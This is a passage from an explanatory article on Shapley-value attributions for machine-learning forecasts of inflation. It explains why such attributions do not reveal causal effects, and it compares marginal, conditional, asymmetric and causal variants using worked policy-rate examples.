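Grouping the predictors can show whether two models really disagree. If a random forest assigns a share of 30 per cent to employment and 10 per cent to unemployment claims, while a neural network does the reverse, both assign 40 per cent to the labour market. Gnasso recommends grouping very closely correlated predictors and suggests using repeated samples to detect when the correlation is a problem. If the estimates vary much more across samples than their standard errors imply, the predictors are too closely related for the formula to work. With economic data, the samples would have to come from a block bootstrap.

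A variable's lags are another natural group. García-García and colleagues describe Vector SHAP, which treats all the lags of one variable as a single player. Buckmann and Joseph's most accurate model with extra lags used four yearly lags of each of the ten variables, or 40 predictors. Treating each variable as one player would reduce the number of coalitions from about a trillion to 1,024, but the attribution would show only the net effect of each variable's lags. In that model, the values of industrial production and share prices 12 months earlier affected the forecast in the opposite direction to their values 24 months earlier.

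The analyst can also build the groups into the model. In *Infusing economically motivated structure into machine learning methods*, Buckmann and Potjagailo separate predictors into economic blocks and add constraints from theory, for example to distinguish the effects of supply and demand on inflation. They report that such models still forecast well. The constraints make the explanation more stable partly by ruling out other explanations in advance, so a result that agrees with the theory is not evidence for it.

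Forecasters can easily add several seeds and several classes of model. Buckmann and Joseph cite research in which neural networks that differed only in their seeds made substantially different predictions on data unlike their training data. A forecaster should therefore compare seeds in unusual months, when policymakers most need an explanation, as well as on average. Comparing model classes can reveal uncertainty that comparing seeds misses. In the study of trend inflation, for example, the explanations of the two networks attributed its rise to different groups of indicators. But agreement among seeds or models does not replace block resampling, because all the models are trained on the same history.

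Finally, the forecaster can repeat the exercise with the data vintages available at the time. In Buckmann and Joseph's real-time test, allowing for the one-month delay in publication raised gradient boosting's error only from 0.62 to 0.63. They used revised figures where the old vintages had gaps, including for consumption before 2004. They did not report attributions for the real-time forecasts, and similar accuracy does not guarantee similar attributions. In the linear example, revising energy-price growth from 8 to 6.5 per cent would cut its attribution from 1.0 to 0.7 points. In a tree-based model, a much smaller revision can have a large effect if it moves a predictor across a split.

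## Does an attribution say what would happen if a variable changed?

A reader could draw three conclusions from a chart that ranks the policy interest rate first among the predictors of inflation: the model used the rate, the rate helps predict inflation, and changing the rate would change inflation. Marginal attributions are evidence that the model used the rate. A PBSV or a Shapley regression can show that the rate predicts inflation. None of these methods shows what would happen to inflation if the central bank changed the rate.

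### A policy rate that predicts inflation

Suppose that a central bank foresees inflation and raises its rate in advance. Let $s$ be the inflationary pressure that the bank foresees, with a mean of zero and a variance of 1. The bank sets its rate, measured from its average, at $r=s+u$, where $u$ is an independent deviation from its usual response, with a variance of 0.25. Inflation a year later, also measured from its average, is

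$$\pi=2s-0.5r+e,$$

where $e$ is noise with a variance of 0.7. Raising the rate by one point therefore lowers inflation by 0.5 points.

A forecaster sees the rate but not the pressure. She can infer from a high rate that the pressure is probably high, since $s$ is $0.8r$ on average. Her best forecast is $2\times0.8r-0.5r=1.1r$, so a rate one point above average gets an attribution of +1.1. The forecast works well. The rate explains half of the variance of inflation, its expected PBSV is −1.5, and its Shapley regression coefficient is 1. But if the bank raised the rate by another point with no change in the pressure, inflation would fall.

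More data would only narrow the confidence interval around 1.1. The relation would also no longer hold if the bank changed its behaviour. If the bank stopped responding to the pressure it foresees, the best forecast would become $-0.5r$.

*Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues in the SHAP software documentation, shows a similar reversal in simulated data on 10,000 subscribers. The sales staff offer larger discounts to customers who seem likely to leave. Customers with larger discounts therefore renew less often, and the discount's SHAP values in an XGBoost model fall as the discount grows, although a discount slightly raises the chance of renewal. Advertising has no effect on renewals in the simulation, yet it is among the model's three most important predictors.

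### What "interventional" means

The marginal value function is also called "interventional", which makes these claims easier to confuse. The intervention changes a number in the model's input, not the economy. Janzing and colleagues note that in the outside world, the predicted quantity may even cause the predictors.

In the example, entering a rate one point higher raises the forecast by 1.1 points, while raising the actual rate by one point lowers inflation by 0.5 points.

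The two would match if the bank published its assessment and the forecaster added it to her model. With enough data, the model would learn $2s-0.5r$, and a rate one point above average would get a marginal attribution of −0.5.

### Putting causes first

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, use causal knowledge to choose the orders in which predictors can arrive. Their formula is

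$$\phi_i=\sum_{\pi}w(\pi)\bigl[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\bigr],$$

where $\pi$ now stands for an order, $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of predictors ahead of $i$ in that order, and the weights $w(\pi)$ sum to 1. Ordinary Shapley values give every order the same weight. To explain a forecast by its root causes, Frye and colleagues give zero weight to any order that places an effect before its known cause. They use conditional payoffs.

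Asymmetric Shapley values require only partial causal knowledge. For a model that predicts incomes from US census data, one analysis placed age, sex, native country and race before the eight other predictors in the causal order and specified no other ordering. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours.

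The method drops symmetry but keeps efficiency, linearity and the null-player requirement. Without symmetry, the attributions can depend on a causal arrow between two inputs even if the arrow represents no real effect. Suppose a model's output is 1 when exactly one of two independent binary inputs is 1, and each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1. When the output is 1, each input has a Shapley value of 1/4. If the analyst declares that the first input precedes the second, the values become 0 and 1/2, even though the first has no influence on the second.

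### Changing the payoff instead

That example comes from Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, who keep all the orders and change the payoff:

$$v_{\text{causal}}(S)=E\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr].$$

Janzing and colleagues start from the same expression, but here the intervention is on the real-world variables, so setting the known predictors can change the missing ones. Setting a variable changes the expected values of its effects but not those of its causes. The resulting attributions still meet all four of Shapley's requirements.

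The analyst must supply at least a partial causal order. For each group of predictors whose order she doesn't know, she must also decide whether they are correlated because of a common cause or because they influence each other. The shapr package can calculate both causal and asymmetric values from this information, as *shapr* (2025) explains.

The table shows the methods applied to the model that includes the bank's assessment, in a month when both $s$ and $r$ are 1. The forecast for that month is 1.5 points above average.

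| Version | Foreseen pressure | Policy rate |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 2.00 | −0.50 |
| Conditional | 0.95 | +0.55 |
| Asymmetric, pressure first | 1.50 | 0.00 |
| Causal | 1.75 | −0.25 |

The conditional attribution of the rate is positive even though the model has the right coefficients, because a high rate is a sign of high pressure. The asymmetric attribution is zero because the rate is exactly what one would expect given the pressure. The causal attribution is −0.25, the average of −0.5 when the rate comes first and zero when it comes second. So even a causal Shapley value computed with the correct causal order is not the effect of raising the rate by one point. Heskes and colleagues also divide each value into direct and indirect effects. The value of 1.75 for foreseen pressure is the sum of a direct effect of 2.00 and an indirect effect of −0.25 through the rate.

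A model of bicycle rentals in Washington made similar forecasts for a day in October and a day in December, both at about 13 degrees Celsius. Marginal Shapley values attributed both forecasts almost entirely to temperature. Causal Shapley values also attributed part of each forecast to the season, which distinguished the cool autumn day from the mild winter one.

### The causal order is an assumption

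Heskes and colleagues also worked out the attributions for four causal structures that would produce the same correlation between two predictors, and Bucur tabulates the results in *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*. The table below uses these results to show how much credit industrial production gets in the earlier example. The model in that example uses employment growth and ignores industrial production, the correlation between the two is 0.8, and the attributions sum to 1.

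| Causal structure | Marginal | Conditional | Asymmetric | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production affects employment | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Employment affects production | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| A common cause affects both | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Each affects the other | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The data cannot show which row applies, because all four structures can produce the same joint distribution. Frye and colleagues advise users to include only causal relations that an expert has checked.

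Attributions also depend on the choice of method when the causal structure is known. García-García and colleagues give the example of a tax cut that raises disposable income and therefore consumer spending, and write that causal Shapley values credit the tax cut as the root cause. But if the model uses only income, the symmetric version of causal Shapley values splits the tax cut's effect equally between the tax cut and income. The tax cut gets full credit only if it comes before income in the ordering of variables.

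Neither method corrects for a missing common cause. If the forecaster leaves the foreseen pressure out of the model, the rate is the only player and gets +1.1 under every version in the policy-rate table, because every version divides the model's forecast. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) instead defines the payoff as the expected outcome after an intervention. In the example, that payoff is −0.5, which has the right sign, but calculating it requires a causal model of how pressure, the rate and inflation are connected, and the attribution no longer adds up to the forecast.

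### Can the attributions reveal a Phillips curve?

Agyekum plots attributions against Canadian unemployment and calls the curve a data-driven analogue to the structural Phillips curve, but later cautions that it is "not a structural causal estimate". The caution is justified because his model omits interest rates, oil prices and anything else that may have moved both unemployment and inflation.

Monetary policy alone could hide a structural relation. Suppose low unemployment raises inflation, but the central bank foresees the pressure and offsets it completely. The data would then show no relation between unemployment and inflation, and the attribution curve would be flat, however steep the structural curve was. Agyekum cites work by Hazell and others that suggests this problem explains part of the apparent flattening of the US Phillips curve.

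He also reversed the exercise by predicting unemployment from the same lags, and again got a mostly downward-sloping curve, this time for inflation. In conventional tests at lags of one and two months, past inflation improved linear forecasts of unemployment, but past unemployment did not improve linear forecasts of inflation. The method can produce a plausible curve with either variable as the outcome, so the curve does not show which one affects the other.

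Pratap and colleagues use stronger wording, concluding from Shapley regressions that expected inflation, past inflation, rainfall and the output gap are "the primary drivers of inflation in India". But those regressions test only whether attributions are associated with outcomes. The claim about expected inflation is especially hard to read causally, because they derive their measure of it from inflation itself, and no policymaker could change that measure without also changing inflation.

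A causal reading is more plausible for rainfall, since neither inflation nor the central bank affects the monsoon. The economist would still have to check that the model had learned rainfall's effect accurately and that other weather conditions did not explain it.

### When a causal reading is defensible

*CAS* (2026) contrasts SHAP's target, the forecast minus a baseline, with a difference between potential outcomes, such as inflation under two different interest rates. It lists the standard conditions for estimating such a difference. For the policy rate, they mean:

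- Well-defined interventions: "raising the rate" has a specific meaning. A surprise increase may have a different effect from one that markets expected.
- Consistency: the inflation that follows a given rate is the inflation that would have followed if someone had deliberately set that rate.
- Conditional exchangeability: among months with the same measured conditions, the rate is unrelated to what inflation would otherwise have been.
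- Positivity: the rate can vary among months with the same conditions.
- Interference: the economist specifies whether one observation's treatment can affect another's outcome. This matters in time series, because this month's rate also affects inflation in later months.

Random assignment makes the treatment unrelated to other causes of the outcome. In the Bank of England's experiment on simpler wording, random assignment of the text supports a causal interpretation of its effect on comprehension. Age was not randomly assigned, so the experiment does not support the same interpretation for age.

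Without an experiment, the economist needs a credible argument that she has measured every important common cause of the variable and the outcome. Dillon and colleagues' model captured the effect of the regional economy on renewals well because, in their simulation, the economy was independent of both the other predictors and the unmeasured causes, a condition that few economic variables meet.

Double machine learning can adjust for common causes if they are measured. In the policy-rate example, the economist first predicts the rate from the foreseen pressure, which leaves an error of $u$. She then predicts inflation from the same pressure, which leaves an error of $-0.5u+e$. Regressing the inflation errors on the rate errors gives the causal effect, −0.5. Dillon and colleagues used this method on the advertising in their simulation and got a p-value of 0.85, so they correctly found no evidence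 of an effect.

The precision of the estimate depends on how much the bank departs from its usual response. With 100 independent observations, the standard error is about 0.17. If the standard deviation of $u$ were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the standard error would be 0.84, larger than the effect.

Adding every available predictor does not solve the problem, because the policy may affect some of them. Suppose half of the policy rate's effect on inflation works through the exchange rate. If the model also includes the exchange rate, the marginal attribution of a one-point increase in the policy rate is −0.25, which is half of the full effect of −0.5.

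### Who benefits from a treatment?

Morzywołek and colleagues, in work first published in 2025, use Shapley values to study why a treatment helps some people more than others. For a person with characteristics $x$, the payoff of a set of variables is the average treatment effect among people who share that person's values of those variables:

$$v(S)=E\bigl[\mu(1,X)-\mu(0,X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

Here $\mu(1,X)$ and $\mu(0,X)$ are the expected outcomes with and without the treatment. The estimand is the resulting Shapley value as a function of $x$. It is one characteristic's share of the difference between the expected effect for a person with characteristics $x$ and the average effect.

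Suppose a vaccine raises an antibody measure by 0.8 on average, by 1.2 among people with low initial levels, by 0.9 in one country, and by 1.4 among people with low initial levels in that country. For someone in the last group, the Shapley method attributes 0.45 to the low initial level and 0.15 to the country, which add up to the 0.6 difference from the average.

The study applied the method to 597 participants in a COVID-19 vaccine trial who had previously been infected. Country and initial antibody levels had Shapley importance significantly above zero. People with lower initial levels gained more from the vaccine. The effect was largest in Ghana and the United States, and the study suggests that differences in earlier Omicron infections may explain the variation between countries. Although country had significant Shapley importance, moving someone to Ghana would not make the vaccine work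 better for them.

The trial randomly assigned the vaccine, but the analysis included only people who received both doses without major protocol violations. If the reasons for exclusion differed between the vaccine and placebo groups, the comparison could lose some of the protection that randomisation provides.

A central bank could also use Shapley values to study whether the effect of a rate rise on inflation varies with household debt. It would first need a credible estimate of that effect at different levels of debt. A large Shapley value for debt would then help to show when rate rises have the most effect, but not whether reducing debt would change their effect.
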